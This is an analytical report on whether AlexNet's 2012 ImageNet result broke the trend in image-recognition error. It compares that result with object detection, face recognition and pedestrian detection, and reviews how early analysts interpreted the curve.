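Three of the four scales show a lasting increase in the rate of improvement, so a slope change describes 2012 better than a level jump unless one insists on raw percentages. On the raw scale, 2012 looks much like a level jump because the average later gain of 2.8 points a year is close to the earlier 2.4. That average combines a fall of 4.3 points a year from 2012 to 2015 with a fall of less than 1 point a year afterward, when there was little error left to remove; a program with an error of 3.57% can't improve by another 4 points.

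Results from the contest's box-drawing task support the same conclusion. The winning error fell from 42.5% in 2011 to 34.2% in 2012, or 0.31 halvings. It then fell to 6.2% by 2017, an average of 0.49 halvings a year. This evidence is weaker, because only two teams entered in 2011 and more than half of the later gain came in 2015 alone.

The estimate of the earlier rate is uncertain because it comes from two contests with partly different categories, but results on the fixed 2010 test images also suggest a low rate. On those images, the best error for an ordinary feature pipeline fell from 28.2% for the 2010 winner to 23.6% for Oxford's Fisher vectors in 2013, or about 0.09 halvings a year. Even the Fisher network, which borrowed an extra layer from deep learning, reached only 20.8%, or 0.15 halvings a year. Feature pipelines were thus improving slowly, although they received less of the field's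 attention after 2012.

The rate of improvement after 2012 is better established than the earlier rate, but it is uneven. According to ImageNet, the classification dataset stayed unchanged from 2012 onwards, so the test images give no reason to doubt the rate. Error fell by 0.73 halvings a year up to 2015 and by only 0.33 a year after that. The 2012 drop equals 0.9 years of progress at the first rate and 2 years at the second. The contest dates make less difference. The organisers announced the 2012 results on 30 September and the 2017 results on 17 July, and counting the 4.8 years between them instead of five full years raises the average from 0.57 to 0.60 halvings a year.

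Effort also grew. The number of entries rose from 29 in 2012 to 172 in 2016, and the best result is likely to be better when there are more entries. The faster progress may therefore be due as much to the number of people working on convolutional networks as to the networks' potential. AlexNet probably attracted many of these people, so it could have caused the change in slope indirectly.

The similarity between the 2012 step and the later yearly gains could also be a coincidence. Nobody had entered a deep network before AlexNet, so the 2012 result included several years of progress that the contest had not recorded. If a good network had competed in 2011, the 2012 step would have been smaller. The contest series may bend in 2012 because it switched that year from tracking one technology to tracking another. On CIFAR-10, the Lugano group's convolutional networks cut error from 19.5% to 11.2%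 between January 2011 and February 2012. That is about 0.7 halvings a year, similar to the rate on ImageNet after 2012, although part of the gain came from averaging several networks.

### Algorithms, computing power and data

The contest winners all used the same training images, which leaves better algorithms and more computing power as the possible sources of their faster progress after 2012.

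Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, isolated the contribution of algorithms by holding accuracy constant. They trained later networks until each matched the 79.1% top-5 accuracy of their copy of AlexNet. They then calculated how many arithmetic operations the training took by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images and the number of passes through them.

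| Network | Reduction in passes | Reduction in operations per pass | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

GoogLeNet needed more than twice as many operations per pass as AlexNet but far fewer passes. By 2019 EfficientNet could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less computation, a halving about every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law, the historical trend in chip efficiency, would have reduced the cost of a given computation by a factor of 11. Together, the two gains would have made it nearly 500 times cheaper to reach AlexNet's accuracy.

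The 44-fold figure is approximate. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If the Toronto team had stopped there, the figure would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also found that a smoother schedule for reducing the size of the training steps often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks by a factor of 2 to 4, without meaningfully changing their final accuracy.

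A bigger limitation for judging whether 2012 was a break is that the measurement starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out AlexNet's own contribution. Matching AlexNet by enlarging an older system might have taken a huge amount of computing power, or might have been impossible. Hernandez and Brown argue that the gains made when a system first reaches a new level are probably larger than the ones they measured, but they did not try to estimate AlexNet's gain.

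Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to 124 published ImageNet results. The model predicts top-1 accuracy from computing power, the number of training images and the year of publication, which is used as a proxy for algorithmic progress.

Dividing the credit is difficult because the factors interact. Suppose a better algorithm alone would raise accuracy from 60% to 70%, more computing power alone would raise it to 66%, and both together would raise it to 80%. The algorithm then adds 10 points if it comes first and 14 if it comes second, while computing power adds 6 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second. Erdil and Besiroglu averaged each factor's contribution over all possible orders, which gives its Shapley value. In this example, the algorithm gets 12 of the 20 points and computing power gets 8.

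The table shows some of their results. ResNet-50 is a smaller version of the 2015 winner. ViT-e is a transformer, a newer kind of network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate to one another.

| Comparison | Reduction in top-1 error (points) | Algorithms | Computing power | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 23.7 | 65% | 35% | – |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 27.6 | 42% | 44% | 15% |
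| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 13.8 | 34% | 41% | 25% |

The first row, which comes closest to the years of the contest, suggests that algorithms contributed about two thirds of the progress and computing power about one third. Data became important later, when companies trained networks on collections other than ImageNet, such as Google's set of 300 million automatically labeled photographs.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given accuracy every nine months, with a 95% range of 4 to 25 months. Hernandez and Brown's slower estimate of 16 months falls within that range. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the halving time also depends on the chosen accuracy. It is 7.7 months for a top-1 accuracy of 60% and less than one month for 88%, because early networks could hardly have reached 88% with any amount of computing power.

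Their model cannot show whether algorithmic progress sped up in 2012 either, because it assumes a constant rate of improvement and includes no feature pipelines as a baseline. They also warn that their data are too poor to tell whether the rate changed.

Spending on computing power, however, clearly departed from its earlier trend. Hernandez and Brown cite an estimate that the computation used in the largest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, after growing for a long time at roughly the rate of Moore's law. The largest of these runs were not in image recognition, so the figure is weak evidence of how much computation the contest winners used. It does show that researchers had become willing to pay for much larger networks, and part of the faster progress on ImageNet may have depended on their continued willingness to do so.

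### The human error rate

The human top-5 error of 5.1% usually given in comparisons with ImageNet programs comes from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues asked two annotators to label test images by choosing up to five of the 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures shown for each category. The first practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500, with an error of 5.1%. GoogLeNet had an error of 6.8% on the same 1,500 images. The second annotator practised on 100 images and then labelled 258 images, with an error of 12.0%.

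The first annotator's error rate of 5.1% was measured on 1,500 images, so sampling error alone gives it a margin of about 1.1 points either way. By early 2015, Google had a network with a test error of 4.8%, too close to 5.1% to establish a difference. The 2015 contest winner, at 3.57%, was clearly better than this annotator, though not necessarily better than people in general. The annotator later gave about 3% as an optimistic estimate of the error rate a person could achieve without careless mistakes. On the 204 images that both annotators labelled, they were both wrong in 2.4% of cases.

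People and programs also failed for different reasons. Only 30 of the 1,500 images were misclassified by both the first annotator and GoogLeNet. About 37% of the annotator's mistakes involved closely related categories, such as breeds of dog, and another 24% came from overlooking a category on the list. These mistakes reflect limits of specialist knowledge and memory more than of eyesight. GoogLeNet confused closely related categories far less often but had difficulty with small or thin objects, photo filters and drawings, which caused the annotator almost no trouble. A program could therefore beat the annotator's 5.1% error rate by distinguishing dog breeds better while still misclassifying images that people recognise easily.

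The year in which programs first beat the human error rate of 5.1% is a poor marker of a break in the trend, because that rate depends on how long one person practised and how many dog breeds the organisers had included.

### A new set of test images

By 2019, researchers had been comparing their programs on the same ImageNet images for years. If they had gradually adapted their designs to those images, the scores would overstate later progress and exaggerate the change in slope.

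Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by collecting 10,000 new images. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, taking photographs from the same website and period and using the same kind of paid workers to check them. They then ran old and new programs, including a Fisher vector pipeline, on both sets of images.

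| Program | Top-1 accuracy, original images | Top-1 accuracy, new images | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Every program did worse on the new images, but their ranking hardly changed. Among the convolutional networks, the newer ones lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones. If researchers had been fitting their programs more and more closely to the old images, the newest programs should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder, but can't rule out a form of overfitting that affected all programs equally.

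The test included Fisher vectors, so the 2012 step can be checked too. On the original images, top-1 error fell by 0.58 halvings from the Fisher vectors to AlexNet and by 1.35 from AlexNet to PNASNet. On the new images, it fell by 0.44 and 1.01. Both gains are about a quarter smaller, so the first step is almost the same size relative to later progress. The Fisher vectors in this test were much weaker than those in the 2012 contest, with a top-5 accuracy 17% lower than the published figure. The test therefore overstates AlexNet's lead, but nothing in the results suggests that the lead was specific to the original images.

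Top-1 error also fell more slowly after 2012 than top-5 error. From AlexNet to PNASNet, one of the best networks of 2018, it fell by about 0.22 halvings a year. In the Toronto team's comparison on the 2010 images, top-1 error was 45.7% for Xerox's pipeline and 37.5% for a single AlexNet, a drop of 0.29 halvings, or 1.3 years of progress at the later rate. The choice of score changes the estimated speed by more than half, but on both scores the 2012 step equalled a little over a year of later progress.

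Small decisions about which images to include had a large effect on accuracy. Recht and colleagues' main test set matched the original in how often workers had agreed that an image showed the named object. They also assembled two other sets from the same pool of photographs. For one of these, they kept only the images with the highest agreement, and average top-1 accuracy was 14 points higher than on the main set. Top-5 accuracy was 10 points higher, which is more than the gap between the weakest and strongest networks they tested, excluding AlexNet and networks designed to match it. An error rate therefore depends on the selection of images as well as the program, so scores from different test sets cannot form one trend line, even when the sets seem almost identical.

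### Ambiguous labels

About 0.3% of the contest's labels were plainly wrong, too few to explain much of the slowdown after 2015. A more common problem is that one photograph can have several reasonable labels. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) cites an estimate that this is true of about a fifth of ImageNet images.

Top-5 error was meant to allow for this, but does so crudely. In an example from Freiesleben and Zezulka, a photograph is labelled "miniature schnauzer". A program that guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan gets full credit. One that guesses standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign and Irish terrier gets none, although all five guesses are plausible for a dog on a street.

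The ambiguity could distort the trend in either direction. A program that recognises everything in a picture may still leave out the one label ImageNet counts as correct, which would make progress in later years look too slow. A program may also learn which of several correct labels ImageNet's workers tended to choose, which would raise its score without any improvement in recognition. Freiesleben and Zezulka report some evidence for the second effect. When researchers rescored programs against expert labels that allowed several answers per image, the gains from one program to the next shrank.

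### Rankings and distances

Freiesleben and Zezulka use a method from psychological testing to examine what can be concluded from ImageNet scores. An intelligence test measures performance on certain questions, and conclusions about intelligence require further assumptions. Similarly, ImageNet measures performance on certain photographs. The conclusion that computers got better at recognising images in general requires assuming that the result also holds for new photographs from the same source, for other collections and for the task as people ordinarily understand it.

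They find that these assumptions hold much better for rankings than for error rates. Programs that do better on ImageNet usually do better on other collections too, but their error rates can change drastically. They consider rankings sufficient for judging whether the field is making progress.

Identifying a trend break requires knowing how much better AlexNet was than Fisher vectors, and ResNet than AlexNet, as well as how they rank. Some evidence suggests that the size of such gains is also similar on other images. Recht and colleagues found that a straight line predicts a program's accuracy on the new images from its accuracy on the old ones, with each point gained on the old images worth about 1.1 points on the new. Freiesleben and Zezulka also describe ImageNot, a deliberately different image collection on which six learning methods that had improved results on ImageNet produced similar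 gains. A large change in slope, from 0.13 halvings a year to 0.57, is thus unlikely to be an artefact of ImageNet's photographs, but the exact ratio between the two rates deserves little confidence.

### ImageNet after the contest

The organisers ended the contest in 2017, marking the last competition with a workshop that July, described in ImageNet's *beyond ilsvrc* (2017). The data-science website Kaggle took over hosting the tasks. Researchers kept publishing ImageNet results, usually as top-1 accuracy on the public validation images, which left more room for improvement than top-5 error.

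By 2021 the best programs trained without extra images had a top-1 accuracy of about 87%. ViT-e, which learned from a much larger outside collection, reached about 91% in 2022. The AI Index (2021), Stanford University's yearly survey, had already noted that performance was starting to flatten on some of the largest vision benchmarks and called for harder ones. Because so many images are ambiguous, top-1 accuracy has little room to rise above about 91%, and a further gain would be hard to interpret. The flattening is therefore weak evidence that image recognition has stopped improving.

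In 2025 and 2026 ImageNet is more useful as a common reference than as a contest. Researchers who build new test collections, such as ImageNot, compare them with ImageNet to check whether past gains carry over. Developers also take networks already trained on large image collections, often ImageNet, and adapt them to tasks with few labelled pictures. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a textbook written largely by an AI model, covers the ImageNet contest in a chapter on "classic architectures" and explains how to adapt trained networks to new tasks in the next chapter.

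## When error rates turned in object detection, face recognition and pedestrian detection

The ImageNet record before AlexNet covers only two contests, but three related tasks have longer records: object detection from 2007, pedestrian detection from 2003 and face recognition from 1993. Convolutional networks took the lead in all three later than on ImageNet, in late 2013 for object detection, in 2015 for pedestrians, and at some point between 2013 and 2018 for faces. Before then, progress in object detection had nearly stalled, while face recognition and pedestrian detection had gone through periods of fast improvement without convolutional networks.

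### Object detection

At the 2012 contest workshop, researchers argued about what AlexNet's win meant. According to Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, the central issue was whether the result would carry over to object detection on PASCAL VOC, where the best score had stalled at about 41%. There were good reasons to doubt that it would, since a detector must also locate objects and VOC's training set was far too small for a network of AlexNet's size.

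Girshick and colleagues got around the shortage of data by training their program, R-CNN, in two stages. The first stage trains a network of AlexNet's design on the 1.2 million labelled photographs of the ImageNet contest, without any boxes. The second stage, known as fine-tuning, replaces the last layer, which has 1,000 outputs, with a new one that has 21, for the 20 VOC classes and the background. Training then continues on boxes cut from VOC photographs, with steps a tenth of the original size, so that the new examples adjust the filters without erasing what the network learned from ImageNet.

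To search a new photograph, R-CNN first generates about 2,000 boxes that might contain an object. It stretches or squeezes the contents of each box to 227 by 227 pixels and runs them through the network, which turns them into 4,096 numbers. A linear support vector machine for each class then uses these numbers to score the box. If two boxes for the same class overlap heavily, R-CNN keeps the one with the higher score. Finally, it shifts the edges of each remaining box to fit the object better.

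R-CNN therefore kept the layout of a feature pipeline and replaced the descriptors. An earlier program from the University of Amsterdam had used the same method of proposing boxes, but described their contents with SIFT and a spatial pyramid, which makes for an unusually direct comparison. These are the scores on the VOC 2010 test images:

| Program | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Deformable part model | 33.4% |
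| Amsterdam, same box proposals as R-CNN | 35.1% |
| SegDPM, the previous leader | 40.4% |
| R-CNN without the final box adjustment | 50.2% |
| R-CNN | 53.7% |

Much of R-CNN's gain came from training on ImageNet. On the VOC 2007 images, the deformable part model scored 33.7%, while a network trained only on ImageNet, with support vector machines on top, scored 46.2%. Fine-tuning raised this to 54.2%, so about 60% of the improvement was there before the filters had adapted to VOC photographs. The earlier programs had no such store of labelled images, so R-CNN's lead over them reflects the extra data as well as the better method.

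The best score on the VOC 2010 images rose from 36.8% in 2010 to 40.4% in 2013, or 1.2 percentage points a year. At that rate, the step to 53.7% equaled 11 years of progress. The paper appeared in November 2013 and was updated in 2014, so the step took little more than a year at most, which leaves a discontinuity of about 10 years. The discontinuity is nearly 12 years if progress is measured by the gap to a perfect score on a log scale. But VOC winners had gained 6.7 points a year from 2007 to 2010, and at that rate the step equaled only two years of progress.

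ImageNet added its own detection contest in 2013, with 200 classes. The first winner, again from Amsterdam, scored 22.6% with hand-designed colour descriptors and used a network only to revise the scores. Other teams relied more on networks and did worse; one scored 1.0%. After the contest, OverFeat, a New York University program that slid a network across the whole image, reached 24.3%, and R-CNN reached 31.4%. Success depended on how a convolutional network was applied to detection, not just on having one.

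The winning score nearly doubled in 2014, to 43.9%, on the same test images. The contest's organisers had added training data, but they estimated that this raised scores by only 3 to 4 points. R-CNN retrained on the larger set scored 34.5%, so more than 9 points came from better networks and better ways of using them. On VOC 2007, replacing the AlexNet design with a 16-layer network from Oxford raised R-CNN's score from 58.5% to 66.0%.

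In object detection, error fell sharply with R-CNN and then kept falling faster than it had before. The gap to a perfect score on the VOC 2010 images had been shrinking by about 2% a year until R-CNN cut it by 22%. Within about another year, newer networks cut the remaining gap by 14% on ImageNet and 18% on VOC 2007. The evidence for the sharp drop is strong because old and new programs ran on identical images, but the evidence for the faster decline afterward covers a single year.

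### Face recognition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took over a series of face recognition tests that the defence research agency DARPA had begun in 1993. The simplest test is verification, in which a program compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. The testers set the program's threshold so that it wrongly accepts one pair of strangers in 1,000, then count how often it rejects two photographs of the same person.

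*Industry faces up to NIST challenge for better biometrics* (Jackson, 2007) gives the results of the early tests, and *Multiple-Biometric Evaluation (MBE) 2010* (Grother, Quinn and Phillips, 2011) gives those of the later ones. The last column converts the results to the log error scale.

| Year | Images | False rejections | Halvings a year since the previous test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | DARPA's first test | 79% | – |
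| 1997 | DARPA's last test | 54% | 0.14 |
| 2002 | Visa photographs | 20% | 0.29 |
| 2006 | Same visa photographs | 2.6% | 0.74 |
| 2010 | Same visa photographs | 0.3% | 0.78 |

Progress appears to have sped up fivefold between the 1990s and 2010. The early part of this acceleration is doubtful because the images changed between 1997 and 2002. The 1993 figure is also uncertain. Route Fifty's *That face! Those eyes! How recognizable?* (2007) gives it as 0.73 instead of 0.79 and says the test was only partly automated.

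The results from 2002 to 2010 are much more reliable because the photographs stayed the same. The 2006 test shows how easily a change of images can mislead. Route Fifty's *We can see clearly now* (2007) reported that false rejections had fallen from 20% to 1%, a factor of 20. On the unchanged visa photographs, they had fallen by a factor of less than 8. On a log scale, the different images account for about a third of the reported 20-fold improvement.

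Face recognition error on visa photographs halved about every 16 months for eight years, faster than the winning ImageNet error fell after 2012. The two rates are not strictly comparable, since visa applicants face the camera and an official checks the picture. Phillips, Grother and Micheals describe a thousandfold drop in error over twenty years, but only for frontal photographs taken in studio-like light. Still, error in a recognition task could fall very quickly in the years before NIST credited convolutional networks with any of the improvement.

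Police photographs are harder because the people in them often turn their heads or pull faces. NIST uses them to test how well programs can find one person among 1.6 million. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, repeated a 2013 search test exactly, with the same images. The table gives the best program's failures in each year.

| Type of failure | October 2013 | June 2018 | Improvement |
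|---|---|---|---|
| Right person not ranked first | 4.1% | 0.23% | 18-fold |
| Right person not in the top 20 | 2.9% | 0.15% | 19-fold |
| Match missed when 1 search in 1,000 may give a false alarm | 9.7% | 1.6% | 6-fold |

NIST announced that the software had become 20 times better. The first two rows fit that figure, but the gain was much smaller under the strict limit on false alarms. That limit matters when nobody has time to check long lists of candidates.

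Searches of police photographs improved much faster after 2013. Between 2010 and 2013, the Japanese company NEC, which had the best program, reduced its misses by about 30%, while other companies reduced theirs by only about 10%. NEC's rate was 0.15 halvings a year. The rate from 2013 to 2018, based on the first row of the table, was 0.89, about six times as fast. However, the 2010 evaluation put the best program's failure rate at about 8%, which would make the earlier rate 0.27 and the later one about three times as fast.

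Patrick Grother, who runs the tests, and his NIST co-authors attribute the gains to the "wholesale replacement" of older methods by convolutional networks. Grother called the progress "revolutionary and not evolutionary" in Route Fifty's *Facial recognition shows big improvements* (2018). NIST did not establish the cause by experiment. Companies submit their programs in a form that hides how they work, and NIST said in a later update that it had learned of the switch from developers. The explanation is credible because the improvement was broad. By 2018, at least 28 developers had beaten the best program of 2013.

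It is harder to tell whether the improvement was sudden or steady, because the exact comparison has only two dates and a sudden improvement in 2015 would produce the same two numbers as a steady one. Progress during 2018 favours a lasting change of slope, since a one-time jump would not have left so much still to gain. Some developers cut their misses by up to a factor of five between February and June, and the best program at the end of the year was substantially more accurate than the best one in June.

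Results on the new police photographs that NIST introduced in 2018 do not belong in this series, because the same programs missed about twice as many matches on them as on the old images across most threshold settings. Comparing 2018 results on the new images with 2013 results on the old ones would underestimate the progress.

### Pedestrian detection

The usual benchmark for pedestrian detection is a set of videos that researchers at Caltech recorded from a car in Los Angeles. The score is a miss rate, the share of pedestrians that a program fails to find, averaged over settings that range from one false alarm per hundred images to one per image. The standard version counts only people who are at least 50 pixels tall and mostly visible.

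*Ten Years of Pedestrian Detection, What Have We Learned?* (Omran, Hosang and colleagues, 2014) reviewed more than 40 programs tested on these videos. The most successful type was the decision forest. For each window in the image, the program computes ten maps: six for edges in different directions, one for the overall strength of edges and three for colour. It adds up the values inside many small squares of these maps. About 2,000 small decision trees compare the sums with thresholds, and the program combines their votes into a score. People choose the maps, and training selects the squares and thresholds.

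| Date | Program | Method | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Viola–Jones | Differences in brightness | 95% |
| 2009 | ChnFtrs | Edges and colour | 56.3% |
| 2013 | ACF+SDt | Edges, colour and motion | 37.3% |
| November 2014 | Katamari | More features, motion and context | 22.5% |
| December 2014 | TA-CNN | Convolutional network | 20.9% |
| June 2015 | Checkerboards | Filtered edge and colour maps | 18.5% |
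| July 2015 | CompACT-Deep | Hand-designed features, then a network | 11.7% |
| 2016 | MS-CNN | Convolutional network | 10.0% |

The miss rate in pedestrian detection fell by 0.13 halvings a year from 2003 to 2013, about the same rate as the ImageNet error from 2010 to 2011. From 2013 to 2015, between ACF+SDt and Checkerboards, it fell nearly four times as fast, by 0.5 halvings a year. Both of those programs used hand-designed features.

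Omran and colleagues credit better features with most of the decade's progress. They rebuilt several generations of detectors in a single framework, changing only the features, and reproduced much of the improvement. They also found that the training data mattered. One detector missed 50.2% of pedestrians after training on an older collection of photographs and 34.8% after training on Caltech's own videos. Some later detectors used ten times as many video frames. Interest in the problem had also revived, and about a third of the detectors in the review date from 2013.

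Neural networks were no better than other methods at this stage. The review found "no clear evidence that deep networks are good at learning features" for pedestrian detection, and predicted that progress would continue to come from better features. But it noted that nobody had yet reported results from a network trained on ImageNet first.

Hosang, Omran and colleagues (2015), four of whom had worked on the review, filled that gap two months later in *Taking a Deeper Look at Pedestrians*. The best earlier network had a miss rate of 37.9%. AlexNet, trained on ImageNet and with only a new classifier on top, did slightly worse at 39.8%. Fine-tuning all its layers on the Caltech videos lowered the rate to 25.9%, and training on ten times as many frames lowered it to 23.3%. This was a large improvement for networks, but it didn't put them clearly ahead. *Pedestrian Detection aided by Deep Learning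 Semantic Tasks* (2014) had just reported 20.9% for TA-CNN, and Checkerboards, which didn't use a network, soon beat both.

An experiment in *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (Zhang, Benenson and colleagues, 2016) helps to explain why networks took so long. Zhang and colleagues used hand-designed detectors to propose boxes and AlexNet to rescore them. Rescoring reduced the miss rate of a weak detector from 48.0% to 28.5%, but raised that of Checkerboards, a stronger one, from 16.1% to 21.0%. (These figures use corrected labels and are lower than those in the table.) AlexNet was good at rejecting trees and traffic lights, but it gave high scores to boxes slightly to one side of a person. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its pooling layers caused this, because they ignore small shifts, which helps in naming an object but not in locating a small one. A 16-layer network, with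 an extra step to adjust the boxes and remove duplicates, reduced the miss rate for Checkerboards' boxes to 11.1%.

Networks took the lead for good in July 2015, as part of a hybrid detector. *Learning Complexity-Aware Cascades for Deep Pedestrian Detection* (2015) describes how it discards most image windows using features that are quick to compute, then applies slower ones, including those from a network, to the few that remain. Cao, Pang and colleagues (2020), in *From Handcrafted to Deep Features for Pedestrian Detection*, list its miss rate as 11.7%. That is 37% lower than Checkerboards' rate, almost exactly the margin by which AlexNet beat the previous ImageNet winner.

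The step equalled five years of progress at the average rate of 2003 to 2013, but only about 16 months at the rate of the two years just before it. Progress then slowed, with the error rate falling further to 10.0% in 2016. The change in 2015 therefore looks most like a one-time drop in the error rate, on top of a faster decline that had begun around 2013 with hand-designed features. Zhang and colleagues had people label the same frames, and the best programs of 2015 made about ten times as many errors as the people did, so the slowdown was not due to a lack of room for improvement. Later scores are difficult to add to the series because many newer programs train and are tested on the corrected labels.

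### Comparison with ImageNet

The next table compares the three records with ImageNet and shows how fast error fell, in halvings per year. For object detection, error means the gap between the score and 100%.

| Task | Networks took the lead | Rate before | Rate after | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | 2012 | 0.13 | 0.57 | Slope change |
| Object detection | Late 2013 | 0.03 | 0.2–0.3 | Large step, then a steeper slope |
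| Face search | Between 2013 and 2018 | 0.15–0.27 | 0.89 | Probably a slope change |
| Pedestrian detection | 2015 | 0.5 | About 0.2 | Level jump after an earlier slope change |

None of the other three tasks broke from its trend in 2012, as image classification did. Object and pedestrian detection improved sharply one to three years after AlexNet, when researchers found a way to make neural networks work for each task. This timing supports the view that the networks themselves caused the breaks. If faster chips or a larger research community had been enough to lower error everywhere, all four error rates should have started falling faster at about the same time. Chips and people still mattered, since networks needed fast chips and progress in pedestrian detection sped up in 2013 as more researchers returned to it.

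However, the four cases are not independent. R-CNN and the pedestrian detector of Hosang and colleagues both started from networks trained on ImageNet photographs, so their success came partly from the success on ImageNet. Face recognition is more independent, because developers trained their networks on large collections of faces.

The size of each break depends heavily on how quickly the older methods were improving. Measured in halvings of the error rate, the step in pedestrian detection (0.66) was about the same size as AlexNet's (0.65). It looks small only because hand-designed detectors had been improving so quickly. At their rate, AlexNet's result would have equaled about 16 months of progress instead of five years. The older ImageNet pipelines might conceivably have sped up in the same way, but their slow progress up to 2013 gives little sign that they were about to.

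## Analysts' first readings of the curve, 2013 to 2017

Between 2013 and 2017, a few analysts collected benchmark scores to forecast progress in AI. They had to judge 2012 without all the results needed to compare the four recognition tasks, which run to 2018. Katja Grace described algorithmic progress in general as incremental, but had no chart that included AlexNet. Sarah Constantin called 2012 a discontinuity and soon afterwards wrote that the same curve looked linear. The Electronic Frontier Foundation plotted the figures without saying whether 2012 was a break in the trend. These readings differ mainly because the analysts used different benchmarks, years and scales.

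### Grace's survey of six fields

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) collected data on logic problems, board games, factoring, physics simulations, optimisation and machine learning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, released the survey on 2 August 2013 (MIRI, 2013). Grace wanted to know how fast an AI might improve once it could help develop the algorithms it ran on. If algorithms usually improve in large jumps, one research group could suddenly get far ahead of the others.

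Grace concluded that improvements are mostly incremental and form a "relatively smooth curve on the scale of years". The vision data behind this conclusion came from nine charts. One showed error rates in the US government's face recognition tests, and the other eight came from slides presented at PASCAL VOC workshops. Six of those eight tracked progress in classification, detection, segmentation and action recognition, mostly from 2008 or 2009 onwards. The other two showed how accuracy depends on the amount of training data.

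None of these charts include AlexNet or the ImageNet contest. AlexNet comes up only in emails, two of which Grace quotes. Yann LeCun, whose group had developed convolutional networks, called the result a "smashing victory" that stunned the whole field. He attributed it to an old method, a very efficient GPU program, a large dataset and eight months of trying out tricks. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who expected most vision and language programs to level off well below human ability, cited the same result as an example of a startling improvement. He was repeating what others had said, and he mistakenly placed the result in the PASCAL VOC contest.

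The conclusion about smooth progress therefore has little bearing on 2012. Grace also applied it less firmly to machine learning than to other fields. She named chess, Go and factoring as areas of fairly consistent progress over a few years, and added that some vision tasks had recently improved faster. Including ImageNet would have been difficult in any case, since only three contests had taken place by August 2013. In an online discussion of the survey, also titled *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, one commenter suspected that Grace had chosen the fields largely by how easy it was to get data. That would fit the vision charts, most of which the VOC organisers had already drawn.

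Grace anticipated the later argument about scales, warning in the survey that when progress slows on one measure, it always accelerates on some other measure. In the survey's face recognition data, for example, false rejections fell by 6.8 percentage points a year from 1997 to 2002 and by only 4.4 points a year from 2002 to 2006, but progress sped up on the log error scale.

AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* later repeated the finding that algorithms improve incrementally. It added that nobody had updated the data since 2013, and that observers generally thought machine learning had progressed more since then.

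### Two readings from 2016

*Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem* (Shakirov, 2016) listed the lowest ImageNet error rates from 2011 to 2015 and extrapolated them. Allowing for wrong labels, Shakirov expected the true error to fall below 2% soon. This was a good short-term forecast, since the 2017 winner had an error of 2.25%, of which wrong labels may account for about 0.3 points.

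A list that starts in 2011 cannot show a break in 2012, because it gives no earlier rate of progress for comparison. Shakirov also used an error of 15.3% for AlexNet, from the version trained on extra photographs. With that figure, error fell by 0.75 halvings in 2012 and by 0.70 a year over the next three years, so progress was faster in 2012. With the comparable figure of 16.4%, error fell by 0.65 halvings in 2012 and by 0.73 a year afterwards, so progress was slower in 2012.

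In December 2016 the blogger flovv, in *The Instant Rise of Machine Intelligence?*, looked for a sudden drop in error on five other benchmarks: MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 (another set of small photographs) and SVHN (house numbers from street photographs). Flovv charted the average and lowest errors reported each year, found no year that stood out, and concluded that progress was "a continuous process".

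These benchmarks were poorly suited to the question. Four of the five had only five or six years of results, almost none from before the rise of deep networks. The fifth, MNIST, had been a benchmark for convolutional networks since 1998. CIFAR-10 also contradicts the conclusion, because 2012 does stand out there. Its lowest published error fell from 18.5% in 2011 to 9.5% in December 2012, then only to 9.3% in 2013. However, the Lugano group's networks produced much of the 2012 drop months before AlexNet.

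Flovv added a note in February 2017 about a more detailed analysis that had found discontinuities in some fields but not in others. Its conclusions match those of Constantin's first post.

### Constantin's first post and its correction

In *Performance Trends in AI*, published in early 2017, Sarah Constantin asked how much deep learning had improved performance in different fields. Constantin charted the best results over time and judged by eye whether deep learning had lifted them above the earlier trend.

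| Field | Did deep learning bring a discontinuity? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Yes | ImageNet accuracy rose sharply in 2012 |
| Speech recognition | Yes | Error dropped in 2011 after levelling off |
| Chess and Go | Not shown | Better hardware and more data might explain the gains |
| Arcade games | Unclear | No earlier results for comparison |
| Translation | Unclear | Human ratings improved, but automatic scores hardly did |
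| Other language tasks | No | Results stayed close to the earlier trend |

Constantin speculated that deep learning might work best on sensory data such as images and sound. The conclusion about language predates large language models. In early 2017, the best programs for some of the language tasks still did not use neural networks.

A jump in a chart of scores against time does not show what caused it. The largest jump in the chess ratings came in 2008, when the rating list moved to faster computers, and deep learning played no part in it. Constantin wrote that the gains in image recognition, too, might be no larger than the extra processing power would explain. This concern is reasonable because AlexNet used graphics processors.

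Constantin also claimed in the post that progress in image recognition was slowing. The ImageNet record looks that way in percentage points, since the winning error fell by 9.4 points in 2012 but by only 0.6 in 2016. Constantin suggested that accuracy might be following an S-shaped curve and approaching its limit.

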